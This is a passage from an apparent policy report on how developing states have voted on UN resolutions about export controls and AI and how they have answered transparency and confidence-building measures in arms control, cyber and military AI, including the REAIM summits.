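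Brazil abstained and complained that China had not included other delegations' proposals to balance the text, but it did not deny that developing countries had grounds for complaint. Brazil also belongs to two supplier regimes, so it had reason to avoid voting against either those regimes or other developing countries. The 43 abstentions in committee are therefore weak evidence of how many governments were content with the suppliers.

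India and the five countries that the November 2026 rule names (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) matter especially for the dispute over chips. None of them co-sponsored the 2021 draft, and India has abstained on China's resolutions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) lists 27 sponsors, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria, Ethiopia, Cambodia and Kazakhstan. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela were also sponsors, but all three were under heavy US sanctions, which gave them a grievance about trade that had little to do with the supplier regimes.

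Other votes at the same 2021 meeting help to show what the resolution's supporters wanted. The committee voted 166 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a US-sponsored text urging states to comply with their non-proliferation and disarmament agreements. Because the UN has only 193 members, at least 48 of the 75 countries that voted for China's draft must also have voted for the American one. These governments saw no contradiction between asking for strict compliance with the treaties and objecting to restrictions on peaceful trade, as one would expect of states that take the peaceful-uses argument seriously.

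The committee also voted 125 to 4, with 51 abstentions, for a text promoting multilateralism in disarmament. At least 50 countries supported that principle but did not vote for China's draft. They may have disliked the draft's wording or not wanted to side with China against the United States, which had asked members to vote no.

China knew that a yes vote could look like taking sides. When the resolution returned to the committee in 2022, its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told delegates that supporting it meant standing with developing countries rather than choosing a camp, according to Xinhua's *联大一委再次通过中国提交的“和平利用”决议*. Pakistan, Cuba and Egypt praised the resolution and said that restrictions on peaceful uses had long troubled some developing countries.

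China voted against the American compliance text in 2021, apparently in part because the United States had sponsored it. Its delegate said that he supported the text's basic elements, but he criticised the US record on disarmament and noted that Washington was lobbying against China's draft.

### Russia's draft on AI

In November 2026, Russia took a related argument about AI to the Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored its draft. The committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the plenary was due to consider it in December.

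Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the sponsors warned against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, and called for developing countries to have wider access to it. Their draft excludes military uses and includes a commitment to human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* adds that the draft covers the digital divide and preserving linguistic and cultural diversity.

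Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments had objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology and helping development. He accused them of using pretexts to postpone important decisions. The privately owned Vedomosti and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* both rely on his remarks to the state news agency RIA Novosti, so neither independently confirms this opponent's account of Western reasons. His complaint about postponement suggests that some delegations considered the draft premature.

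The split looks odd given the draft's official subject. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), the draft's title describes it as support for the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly had created both by consensus in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks and opportunities of AI, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy. According to the UN's report of that session, the European Union welcomed the agreement, and Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, urged every delegation to support it. Iraq also said that AI's benefits depended on rules that ensure equitable access.

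European governments are therefore unlikely to have voted against Russia's draft because they opposed the panel or the dialogue. They may have objected to the passages on monopoly and access, or seen no need for another resolution on bodies that already had a mandate. Russia's war in Ukraine also gave them a strong reason to deny Russia a diplomatic success, whatever the text contained.

The US objection was probably broader. In 2025, the United States opposed a resolution on military AI, which the General Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that the US argued that UN decisions about how AI should develop would seriously infringe countries' sovereignty and hold back innovation. CNews reports that a US representative again rejected global governance of AI at a Security Council meeting in September 2026. China's ambassador,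 Fu Cong, replied that certain major powers were using this position to try to preserve their technological superiority. President Trump had given some support to that reading when he told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

Russia's new draft on AI won 44 per cent of the votes, about the same as the 43 per cent that China's new draft on peaceful uses won in its first committee vote five years earlier. That vote is a fairer comparison than the 58 per cent China's resolution won in 2024, which was in a plenary vote on a text that members had already adopted twice. The gap between 44 and 58 per cent is therefore weak evidence that fewer governments object to concentrated control of AI than to export controls in general.

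The two drafts also attracted different supporters. Brazil, India, Egypt, Iran, Qatar and China voted for Russia's text, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Brazil and India had abstained on China's text, which criticises the supplier regimes they belong to, whereas the reported passages of Russia's draft concern access and monopoly. India also has a border dispute with China and a long partnership with Russia, so its support for only Russia's draft could reflect the wording, the sponsor or both.

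### AI resolutions without a vote

In 2024, the Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on international cooperation to build AI capacity. The Chinese text called on the international community to help developing countries gain access to AI, and about 140 countries backed it, according to Vedomosti. The two governments supported each other's resolutions even though the United States was already restricting chip sales to China.

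They could do so because neither resolution required a supplier to lift a control. A government can favour wider access to AI and still refuse a licence for a particular chip. The 2024 agreement shows that nearly all governments accept access as a goal, but not that they agree on whether the chip rules stand in the way.

Timing also partly explains the contrast with the Russian vote. The US administration that took office in January 2025 has been much more hostile to UN work on AI than its predecessor. The two results alone don't show how much of the later division came from that change and how much from Russia's sponsorship or its language about monopoly.

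### How much weight the votes can bear

Voting yes is easy for a government. On 2 December 2024, the day it adopted China's resolution, the plenary dealt with 72 texts and held nearly 200 recorded votes in two meetings, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. A government that votes yes does not have to buy from a different supplier, give up a licence or turn down an American investment. It may also vote yes as a favour to China, a major lender and trading partner. Pressure can also come from the United States. A small country that supported China in 2021 did so after the United States had asked it not to, so its vote is somewhat better evidence of conviction.

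By voting yes, a government also endorses a weaker claim than the charge of dominance discussed in the previous section. A delegate can consider some restrictions "undue" because licensing officials are slow or overcautious, without thinking that suppliers use them to protect a technological lead. Another delegate may think suppliers do this but abstain because the country belongs to a supplier regime or distrusts China. The share of governments that see export controls as an instrument of dominance could therefore be higher or lower than the 58 per cent in 2024.

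The Assembly also gives each country one vote, whatever its stake in the technology. Kiribati, a Pacific state with about 130,000 people, co-sponsored China's draft in 2021, while India, with more than a billion people and a large software industry, has abstained. A chip supplier trying to predict how its customers will react can learn more from India's abstention than from Kiribati's support.

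## How have distrustful states answered transparency offers in other fields?

The transparency measures a government joins are better evidence of what it will accept than its UN votes, because joining commits it to sending in data, answering messages or admitting inspectors. In the six cases below, most developing states took part or gave their support at some point. The open refusals came mainly from a small group that included Brazil, Egypt and Pakistan. These states feared losing a right or complained that a measure ignored a rival's weapons, but they seldom objected to disclosure itself.

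The participation totals do not separate developing states from others, but they imply a rough minimum. About 60 UN members are outside the G77, so if 125 states take part in a measure, at least 65 or so must be developing states.

### Two yearly forms

Iraq bought a large arsenal abroad before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After the Gulf War, Japan and several European governments proposed that states report their arms trade to the UN, and in 1991 the General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms. Each year, states report their exports and imports of small arms and of seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. They may also disclose which weapons they hold and what they buy from their own factories.

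According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 states have reported at least once, which means at least 115 developing states have. Far fewer states report in any one year. The United Nations (2024) put the share at 37 per cent of members, or about 71 states. Even if all 71 were developing states, about 60 other developing states would not have reported.

The Arab states object that the Register omits weapons of mass destruction. The Arab League restated this position in a document reproduced in the United Nations' *Nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East* (2002), and Egypt repeated it on the League's behalf three years later, according to the United Nations' *Official Records* (2005). Almost all outside experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. The Register allows Israel to report its aircraft imports without disclosing the weapons its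 neighbours fear most.

The Register also reveals more about states that import their heavy weapons, as most developing states do, than about states that build their own. A state that imports all its tanks has to report every new one, while a state that builds its own can leave them out.

The Arab objection makes sense in the Middle East, but it cannot explain why so many states with no nuclear-armed neighbour fail to report. Secrecy doesn't explain it well either, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently, according to UNODA, and many of a non-reporting state's purchases therefore appear in the sellers' reports.

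The second yearly form belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has no inspectors, so in 1986 its members agreed to exchange information as a partial substitute. They declare high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine plants. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization* (2025) counts 17 declarations in 1987, 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. About 60 per cent of the treaty's nearly 190 members now take part, including at least 50 developing states.

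According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page, outsiders can open a country's declaration only if its government has consented. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists this restricted access among the scheme's weaknesses, along with low participation, doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and too little analysis. A country with few laboratories may see little point in exchanging declarations if it has nobody to study the ones it receives.

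Treaty members have mostly treated missing declarations as a practical problem. An official told a United Nations briefing in August 2025 that in 2012 and 2013 members had discussed how to enable fuller participation, and that between 2018 and 2020 they had returned to the quantity and quality of declarations. The treaty's small support unit used voluntary contributions to open an electronic platform in 2018. The declaration forms have not changed since 2011.

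### A missile code from outside the UN

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime drafted the first version of the Hague Code of Conduct and then invited other states to negotiate it. Governments launched the Code in November 2002. Subscribing states give notice before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket. They also send a yearly declaration of their missile policy, which is supposed to include the number and general class of missiles launched in the past year. Austria runs the website where they exchange these documents, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains.

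The Code's origin gave developing states a reason to distrust it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes the Code's purpose as strengthening the missile supplier regime. So some of the governments that refused to sell rocket technology were asking would-be buyers to tell them about their launches. But unlike the regime, the Code is open to every state, as noted in *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

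Most developing states overcame any such distrust. The Code began with 96 subscribers and had 144 by February 2020, at least 80 of them developing states. Argentina and Nigeria have chaired it, and Jordan took over from Uruguay in May 2026, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026). Many of these countries have no ballistic missiles, so they have little to declare. The European Union has also paid about 1 million euros up to 2025 for meetings to attract and inform members, according to the Consortium's *Welcome Package* (2024).

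The states that stayed out had more to disclose. They include China, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt and Brazil, all of which have had missile or space-launch programmes. Critics of the Code complained that suppliers had drafted it outside the UN, that it left out cruise missiles and that it offered no help with civilian rockets in return.

Supporters answered the complaint about the UN by putting resolutions on the Code to the General Assembly. In December 2020 the Assembly adopted one by 176 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026). At least 30 UN members must therefore have voted for it without subscribing to the Code. Perhaps they had no objection to the Code but did not think joining was worth the work.

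Some outsiders give notice of launches in other ways. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had notified them before a missile test, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. The US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours beforehand and contained too little detail. China can decide for itself whom to tell and how much. Pakistan and India have had an agreement since 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles.

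India stayed out of the Code for more than 13 years, then joined on 1 June 2016 and entered the Missile Technology Control Regime later that month. Entry to the regime required the consent of every existing member, and subscribing to the Code was an easy way for India to show that it would behave like one. Subscribing had also become less risky, because India already notified its main rival of missile tests and its missile programme was too far advanced for disclosure to endanger it much. Given how close the dates are, the prospect of membership probably decided when India joined the Code, even if the lower risk made the decision easier.

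### Inspectors from Vienna and from next door

In a standard safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks it. Iraq showed the weakness of this arrangement by running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. The Protocol goes beyond a confidence-building measure because it is legally binding once in force. But states may choose whether to conclude one, so opponents of making it compulsory describe it as a voluntary confidence-building measure.

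By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and 47 had only the agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. At least 75 of the 137 are developing states. Participation in the Protocol is high for an intrusive measure, although a country with no reactors has little for inspectors to visit.

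NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) reports that the recognised nuclear-weapon states have repeatedly called on every country to adopt the Protocol. They have also argued that adoption should be a key standard for judging a state's commitment to the NPT. Some non-nuclear states reply that existing inspections are sufficient and that the Protocol is unnecessary and burdensome. They can also point out that the NPT does not subject the nuclear-weapon states to the same full safeguards.

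Egypt refuses the Protocol and links the refusal to Israel's position outside the NPT. It does not want to give more information about a civilian programme while its neighbour has a nuclear arsenal that nobody inspects. The Arab League makes much the same complaint about the arms Register.

Brazil opposes turning the Additional Protocol, a voluntary step, into the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that tracks nuclear disarmament. If the Protocol became the standard, a state without one would look suspicious even though it had broken no promise. Brazil has also moved closer to the critics of export controls in recent years. SIPRI notes that Brazil abstained on China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2022 but voted for it in 2024.

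South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT, and it concluded a Protocol in 2002. It wants other states to adopt the Protocol too, but only voluntarily. A draft final document at an NPT review conference was similar. It described the decision as sovereign but encouraged every member to adopt the Protocol.

Brazil admits foreign nuclear inspectors. Brazil and Argentina had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear work, but in 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Through ABACC, the two countries inspect each other, as Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so ABACC supplements international safeguards.

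The contrast suggests that Brazil accepts inspections when it helped to write the rules and can inspect the other side in return. But ABACC checks nuclear material that the two governments have declared, while the Protocol would also allow the IAEA to ask about and visit places where there is no such material, such as workshops that make centrifuges. Brazil enriches uranium with its own centrifuges and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so it might refuse such visits even if the inspectors were Argentine. Because the two countries have not given ABACC the powers in the Protocol, it is hard to tell how much of Brazil's refusal is about who inspects and how much about what they could see.

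### A fuel guarantee that looked like a trap

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. The centrifuges that make this fuel can also make material for a bomb, so supporters of an international fuel bank wanted countries to buy fuel instead of building their own enrichment plants. A country would hesitate to do this if it feared that suppliers might cut it off for political reasons, so the bank would keep a reserve for that emergency.

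The bank was a supply guarantee and disclosed almost nothing about other states. It belongs with the other cases because its sponsors also hoped to reassure countries that distrusted suppliers. They tried to do so by promising those countries something valuable.

Russia offered to keep 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. As Horner describes the plan in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, a customer would pay the IAEA in advance, and Russia would send the uranium to St Petersburg, where the agency would take ownership and immediately pass it to the customer. To qualify, a country had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection and have no safeguards dispute before the IAEA's board.

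The board usually decides by consensus, but on 27 November 2009 Russia asked for a vote. Twenty-three countries supported the plan and eight opposed it: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. India, Kenya and Turkey abstained, and Azerbaijan was absent. A diplomat told Horner that the countries withholding support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights", the NPT rights on which the peaceful-uses argument is based. The resolution said the plan would not affect those rights, but this did not persuade those countries.

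Their suspicion came partly from some early proposals for fuel banks, which would have required customers to give up enrichment. Later versions dropped the condition, but a country could still worry that once the bank existed, suppliers would say it no longer needed enrichment and use this as a reason to refuse it equipment. Its treaty rights would not have changed, but they would have become harder to use.

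An argument over the word "sensitive" reflected the same fear. Some IAEA members objected to discouraging any peaceful technology because of its "alleged" sensitivity. The agency's staff replied that its board had already classed enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel as sensitive. Corey Hinderstein of NTI thought this debate had lost touch with reality, because a future government could misuse enrichment technology even if the present one had no plans to. She was right about the danger, but her point does not address the objectors' complaint that suppliers would apply the label to new programmes while keeping their own plants.

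NTI had been promoting a second bank, which the IAEA itself would own. In 2006 NTI pledged $50 million if governments gave another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway and two Gulf members of the G77, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, provided that money. The fund would buy 60 to 80 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one typical reactor once.

The board approved this plan on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* gives several reasons for the change. The United States had lobbied hard and learned from the Angarsk vote, when some countries complained that they had too little time to consider the proposal. The new document was also more explicit that a country could take fuel from the bank and still be free to enrich its own uranium.

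The third reason was that the board's membership had changed. Of the eight countries that had opposed Angarsk, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia were no longer on the board. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. Excluding China, ten of the 17 developing states on the board supported the plan, compared with six of 16 the year before. The clearer text and the lobbying may have persuaded some opponents to let the bank go ahead, but none of the eight voted for it.

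India first abstained and later supported the fuel bank, although it could not receive fuel from it because much of India's nuclear programme was outside safeguards. It said it would like to take part as a supplier. This fits its behaviour towards the supplier regimes, which it criticised and then joined.

The bank also had practical gaps. Trend, a news agency in Azerbaijan, pointed out that a country could receive uranium and still find nobody willing to make it into fuel rods. Iran had said it needed to enrich uranium because it could not rely on buying fuel. Iran Times called the bank a direct response to that complaint, but the rules excluded Iran because it was not complying with its IAEA obligations. Iran's foreign minister said his country would accept the bank if it had a branch in Iran.

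### Contact points for cyber incidents

When hackers damage a power grid, the government may not know who attacked it or whom to call abroad. Regional organisations were the first to agree CBMs for such cases, including the OSCE, the Organization of American States, the ASEAN Regional Forum and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). An ECOWAS directive, for example, provides for diplomatic and technical contact points and ways to share information.

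At the UN, selected groups of experts proposed a worldwide list of contacts in 2015. A working group open to all UN members then negotiated the details from 2021 to 2025 under a chairman from Singapore. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) counts 35 delegations that spoke on CBMs at least ten times, of which 21 were developing states other than China, including Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Pakistan.

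The resulting directory lists diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can contact during an incident. The UN periodically emails them and asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. When the directory opened in May 2024, 92 states had named a contact. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Russia told a UN meeting in July 2026 that 125 had joined. At least 65 of these are developing states. Cuba, which voted against the Angarsk fuel reserve, said it had named its contacts.

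Governments agreed to the directory only after long arguments about sovereignty. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned against using CBMs to interfere in a state's internal affairs. The United States and China also hesitated at first. The chairman therefore proceeded in small steps, and proposals for tests and exercises gained more support once their sponsors presented them as ways to make the directory work. Delegations did not support a proposal to disclose states' cyber capabilities. All eight global CBMs they adopted are voluntary, and the seven besides the directory consist mainly of dialogue, training and the exchange of policies and good practice.

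Some states also proposed a CBM on market access during the negotiations, but the United States, Britain and the Netherlands criticised it, and several delegations called for its deletion. In July 2026 Iran asked the UN to add access to cybersecurity products and tools as a new CBM. Cuba said that states could build confidence by refraining from unilateral coercive measures that restrict access to digital technology. US sanctions gave both countries their own reasons to ask. Even so, in this case states that complain about restrictions made the offer, and Western suppliers refused it.

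States can join the directory without using it. Russia complained that some listed contacts could not be reached or had no authority to deal with incidents, and that certain capitals ignored its requests for political reasons. It presents the directory as an alternative to public accusations, which it calls unsubstantiated. Tonga, by contrast, joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible for a cyberattack on its health system, after its existing contacts abroad had helped it respond quickly. Australia warned against overwhelming small countries with requests. Argentina's delegate said that success would depend not only on tests but also on whether governments trusted the directory enough to use it when they needed it.

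Russia is competing for developing states' goodwill in this field. It paid for seminars on the directory in 2025, and at the July 2026 session it announced cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

### Which features mattered?

The table includes ABACC as a comparison for the Additional Protocol.

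| Measure | Who wrote it | Is disclosure reciprocal? | Benefits attached | How intrusive | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | General Assembly, after Japanese and European proposals | In form, but importers reveal more than arms makers | None | Low | About 71 states in a year; 175 at least once |
| Biological declarations | Treaty members | Yes, among states that report | None directly | Low to moderate | 113 states in 2024 |
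| Hague Code | Missile suppliers first, then a wider group | Yes, among subscribers | None | Low to moderate | 144 states in 2020 |
| Additional Protocol | IAEA board | No | None directly | High | 137 states at the end of 2024 |
| ABACC | Argentina and Brazil | Yes | A check on a rival | High | Both states |
| Fuel bank | NTI, donor governments and the IAEA | No, it links a supplier and a customer | Emergency fuel | Full safeguards required | 28 of 35 board members voted yes |
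| Cyber directory | All UN members | Yes | Training | Very low | 125 states in July 2026 |

A measure's intrusiveness is a poor predictor of whether states will take part. Almost twice as many states have accepted the Additional Protocol, which involves inspections, as report to the arms Register in a given year. South Africa accepted the Protocol but would not vote for a fuel bank that required no new inspections of the country. The most intrusive measures may still deter the few states with something to hide or protect, as the Protocol seems to deter Brazil.

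Offering benefits did not guarantee a welcome either. The fuel bank offered the most valuable benefit and met the most organised resistance, because its opponents saw it as a substitute for a technology they wanted to keep as an option. Training for the cyber directory raised no such fear, because a government gives up nothing by learning how to answer a request during an incident.

How much authorship matters is harder to judge. Missile suppliers drafted the Code, yet it has more members than the directory that all UN members negotiated, though the directory is much newer and could still catch up. Authorship seems to matter more to the states with most at stake. Egypt, Iran and Pakistan stayed out of the Code but took an active part in the cyber talks. Authorship may not be the main reason, because the Code requires notice of missile launches, while the directory requires only an official's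 contact details.

The evidence for reciprocity is better, although it comes from only two pairs of neighbours. Brazil accepts nuclear inspections from Argentina, and Pakistan exchanges missile notices with India while refusing to do so through the Hague Code of Conduct. In each pair, both states had information the other wanted.

A regional measure does not help a government if the state it fears is outside the region or much stronger. In November 2026, 180 states supported a draft by Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms, and only India and Israel voted against it. India's delegate said that security concerns do not stop at regional borders, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). He did not name a country, but an arms balance with Pakistan would ignore India's dispute with China.

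Most of the refusals fit a pattern of states fearing that they will lose options. Brazil worries that a voluntary Protocol will become compulsory. The opponents of Angarsk worried that guaranteed fuel would become a reason to deny them enrichment. In the cyber talks, states that insisted on sovereignty joined once the measures were voluntary and the list of contacts carried no wider duties. The Arab objection to the arms Register is different because it concerns a rival's weapons that the Register leaves out. Egypt has made a similar objection to the Protocol.

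These are the reasons governments gave, and they may have had others. A state that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would also cite its right to civilian technology. But the fuel-bank opponents included Pakistan, which already had nuclear weapons, and countries with no known weapons programme, so one hidden motive is unlikely to explain all eight votes.

### Too few people to fill in the forms

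Many states may take no part because they lack staff. Vanuatu told the UN in July 2026 that small administrations had to run several cyber networks at once, often through "the same handful of officials". Tonga, the Philippines and Botswana also cited limited resources or a need for training and technical help. The same officials may also handle arms reports and biological declarations.

The figures partly support this explanation. The arms Register and the biological declarations require new work every year, and they have the lowest participation in the table apart from ABACC, which has only two possible members. States join the Code or the directory with a single decision. The Code then requires little yearly work from a country with no missiles, and its totals do not show how many subscribers send declarations. Although 175 states have reported to the Register at least once, only about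 71 report in a given year. This gap also suggests that most governments do not object in principle, since a government that rejected the Register as unjust would be less likely to have reported at all.

Training offers a way to test whether states fail to report to the Register because they lack staff and knowledge. In May 2025, officials from more than 30 countries attended workshops on how to prepare reports, according to UNODA's *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops* (2025). The organisers held them in French and Spanish as well as English for the first time. If those countries now report more often than similar ones that did not attend, a lack of staff and knowledge was probably a large part of the problem. But governments that send officials to a workshop are already more willing to report, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

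Lack of staff cannot explain the refusals by Brazil and Egypt. Both have large diplomatic services and have spent years arguing against measures that would have taken less effort to join. For smaller states, indifference is another possible explanation. A country that imports few weapons and has no hostile neighbour gains almost nothing from reporting to the Register and faces no penalty for not reporting.

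Regional rivalry can also produce a refusal that looks like distrust of the West. Egypt would probably object to any measure that ignored Israel's nuclear weapons, whoever wrote it. China stays outside the Hague Code even though it is strong enough to ignore Western pressure and has a seat at every major UN negotiation. The best evidence that governments distrust whoever proposes a measure comes from the fuel bank, where they rejected a written assurance about their rights, although even there the first plan they opposed was Russian.

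## Which confidence-building measures have been offered for AI, and who has joined?

Researchers have proposed confidence-building measures for many kinds of AI since 2023, but governments have adopted them mainly for military AI, where participation is voluntary. In 2025, more than 100 developing states voted for UN talks on military AI, which the United States and Russia opposed. But by about July 2026, only ten had endorsed the latest text from the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on "responsible AI in the military domain" that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

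### A workshop of AI companies and universities

In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on CBMs for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. People from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society took part. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, list the measures they proposed:

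- crisis hotlines between governments
- incident sharing, in which companies or governments tell one another about failures and misuse
- model, transparency and system cards, documents in which a developer describes what a model can do and what risks the developer found
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people recognise material made with AI
- joint red teaming, in which outsiders help to search a model for weaknesses, and table-top exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis
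- sharing of datasets and of the tests that developers use to evaluate models

The participants worried that AI could contribute to human rights abuses, spread unconventional weapons or lead governments to misread one another and escalate a crisis. The worry about escalation resembles the fear of surprise attack behind the Helsinki measures. None of these concerns is about governments being unable to buy chips.

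None of the 23 named authors worked for an institution in a developing state. One worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, and the rest worked for American companies, universities and research groups. Some participants chose to stay anonymous, so the workshop may have been more international than the author list.

A country with no large AI developers could still answer a hotline, report incidents and join an exercise. It would have no system cards or model evaluations to share, so most disclosure would come from the United States and a few other countries. This should make the measures easy for a developing state to accept, since it would learn more than it disclosed. But it would have little to offer in return, and the developers could stop disclosing at any time.

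In the proceedings, Shoker and colleagues also explain why companies might agree to disclose anything. Research into making models safer is largely separate from research into making them more capable, so a company can publish the first and withhold the second. They call this an "unintended silver-lining". It makes sense for security, because a rival learns how to test a model for dangerous knowledge without learning how to build a better one. A government that wants wider access to AI would see it differently, since it would learn about the risks of a technology it still could not obtain.

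According to the proceedings, CBMs can also save time and money in bargaining by involving fewer parties than a treaty. They can "start small" and grow into formal rules. A state outside the small group might object that a voluntary step was turning into a standard, as Brazil does with the Additional Protocol.

### What diplomats told UNIDIR

Puscas asked governments this question for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). At the end of May 2024, delegates from all of the UN's regional groups met privately to discuss ten proposed CBMs. They scored the ways of carrying out each one from 1 to 4, first for political acceptability and then for expected impact. The table shows some of the average scores. A legal review checks whether a new weapon would comply with international law.

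| Proposed measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Fund or provide training in legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Disclose how the state conducts legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
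| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates found providing training in legal reviews more acceptable than disclosing how their own governments carried them out. They liked national strategies best, perhaps because a government can write one without making commitments to anyone else. New institutions scored lowest, which Puscas suggests was because delegates wanted to avoid duplicating existing talks and small delegations lacked the people to attend more meetings.

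The scores differ only slightly, and the study does not separate developing states from the rest. Puscas presents the results as an illustration of what these delegates thought, and a larger group might have scored the measures differently. Still, the results suggest that governments were more willing to discuss AI than to set up new bodies for the purpose.

Several delegates wanted the process to include the Global South and countries that do not develop AI, and they said that trust would depend on narrowing the gap between those countries and those leading in AI. They also wanted capacity-building, meaning training and other help for weaker administrations, to go further than it had in other fields, partly because some CBMs might eventually become legally binding.

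Training may not be enough, however. Puscas reports that a lack of trained staff has reduced the number of biological declarations, but that unwillingness to take part has been a bigger and more persistent problem. Some delegates at the 2024 workshop also worried that talk of CBMs exaggerated AI's risks and neglected its uses in development. Training officials would not by itself make a government with that concern more willing to take part.

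The delegates disagreed about how many countries a CBM should start with. Some pointed out that regional measures had worked well in cyber diplomacy. Others warned that small groups would develop their own ideas of risk, which would be "impossible" to turn into common ones later. Their warning directly challenges the company workshop's case for fewer parties, and it would matter most to states that are rarely in the first group.

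### The US declaration and the first two REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration sets out non-binding guidelines for armed forces, and its endorsers included a few developing states, including Liberia, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore. Participants held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025.

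The developing states that joined the US declaration lost its working groups because of an election in the United States. The loss was small, since the guidelines were voluntary and a government could keep following them on its own. But a state deciding whether to trust the next American offer has reason to ask how long it will last.

The REAIM summits drew wider support. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the outcome of the Hague summit. In September 2024, more than 60 endorsed the outcome of the Seoul summit, but China did not. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to wording on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

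### A Coruña and the plan for Nairobi

Support fell at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 35 of 80 states had signed its recommendations. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, reported 85 states in attendance and 40 endorsers by late February. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45 states, which do not include the United States or China.

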